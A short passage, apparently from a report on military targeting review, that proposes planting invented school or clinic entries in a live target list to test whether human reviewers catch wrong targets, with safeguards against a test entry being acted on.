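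Planners could run a similar test during their ordinary work by adding a few invented buildings to the list of targets awaiting review, each with a recent photograph that shows it to be a school or a clinic. The reviewers would know that such entries exist, but not which ones they are. This would show better than any simulator whether reviewers catch wrong targets, but it would be riskier because the system could treat a test entry as real. GAO traced the false alarm of November 1979 to test data that had got into the live warning system. Every planted entry would need coordinates in empty sea and a marker that the reviewers can't see, and software at the launch stage would have to reject anything that carries the marker. Before planners add any entries to the live list, somebody outside the test team should try to get a marked entry past that software.
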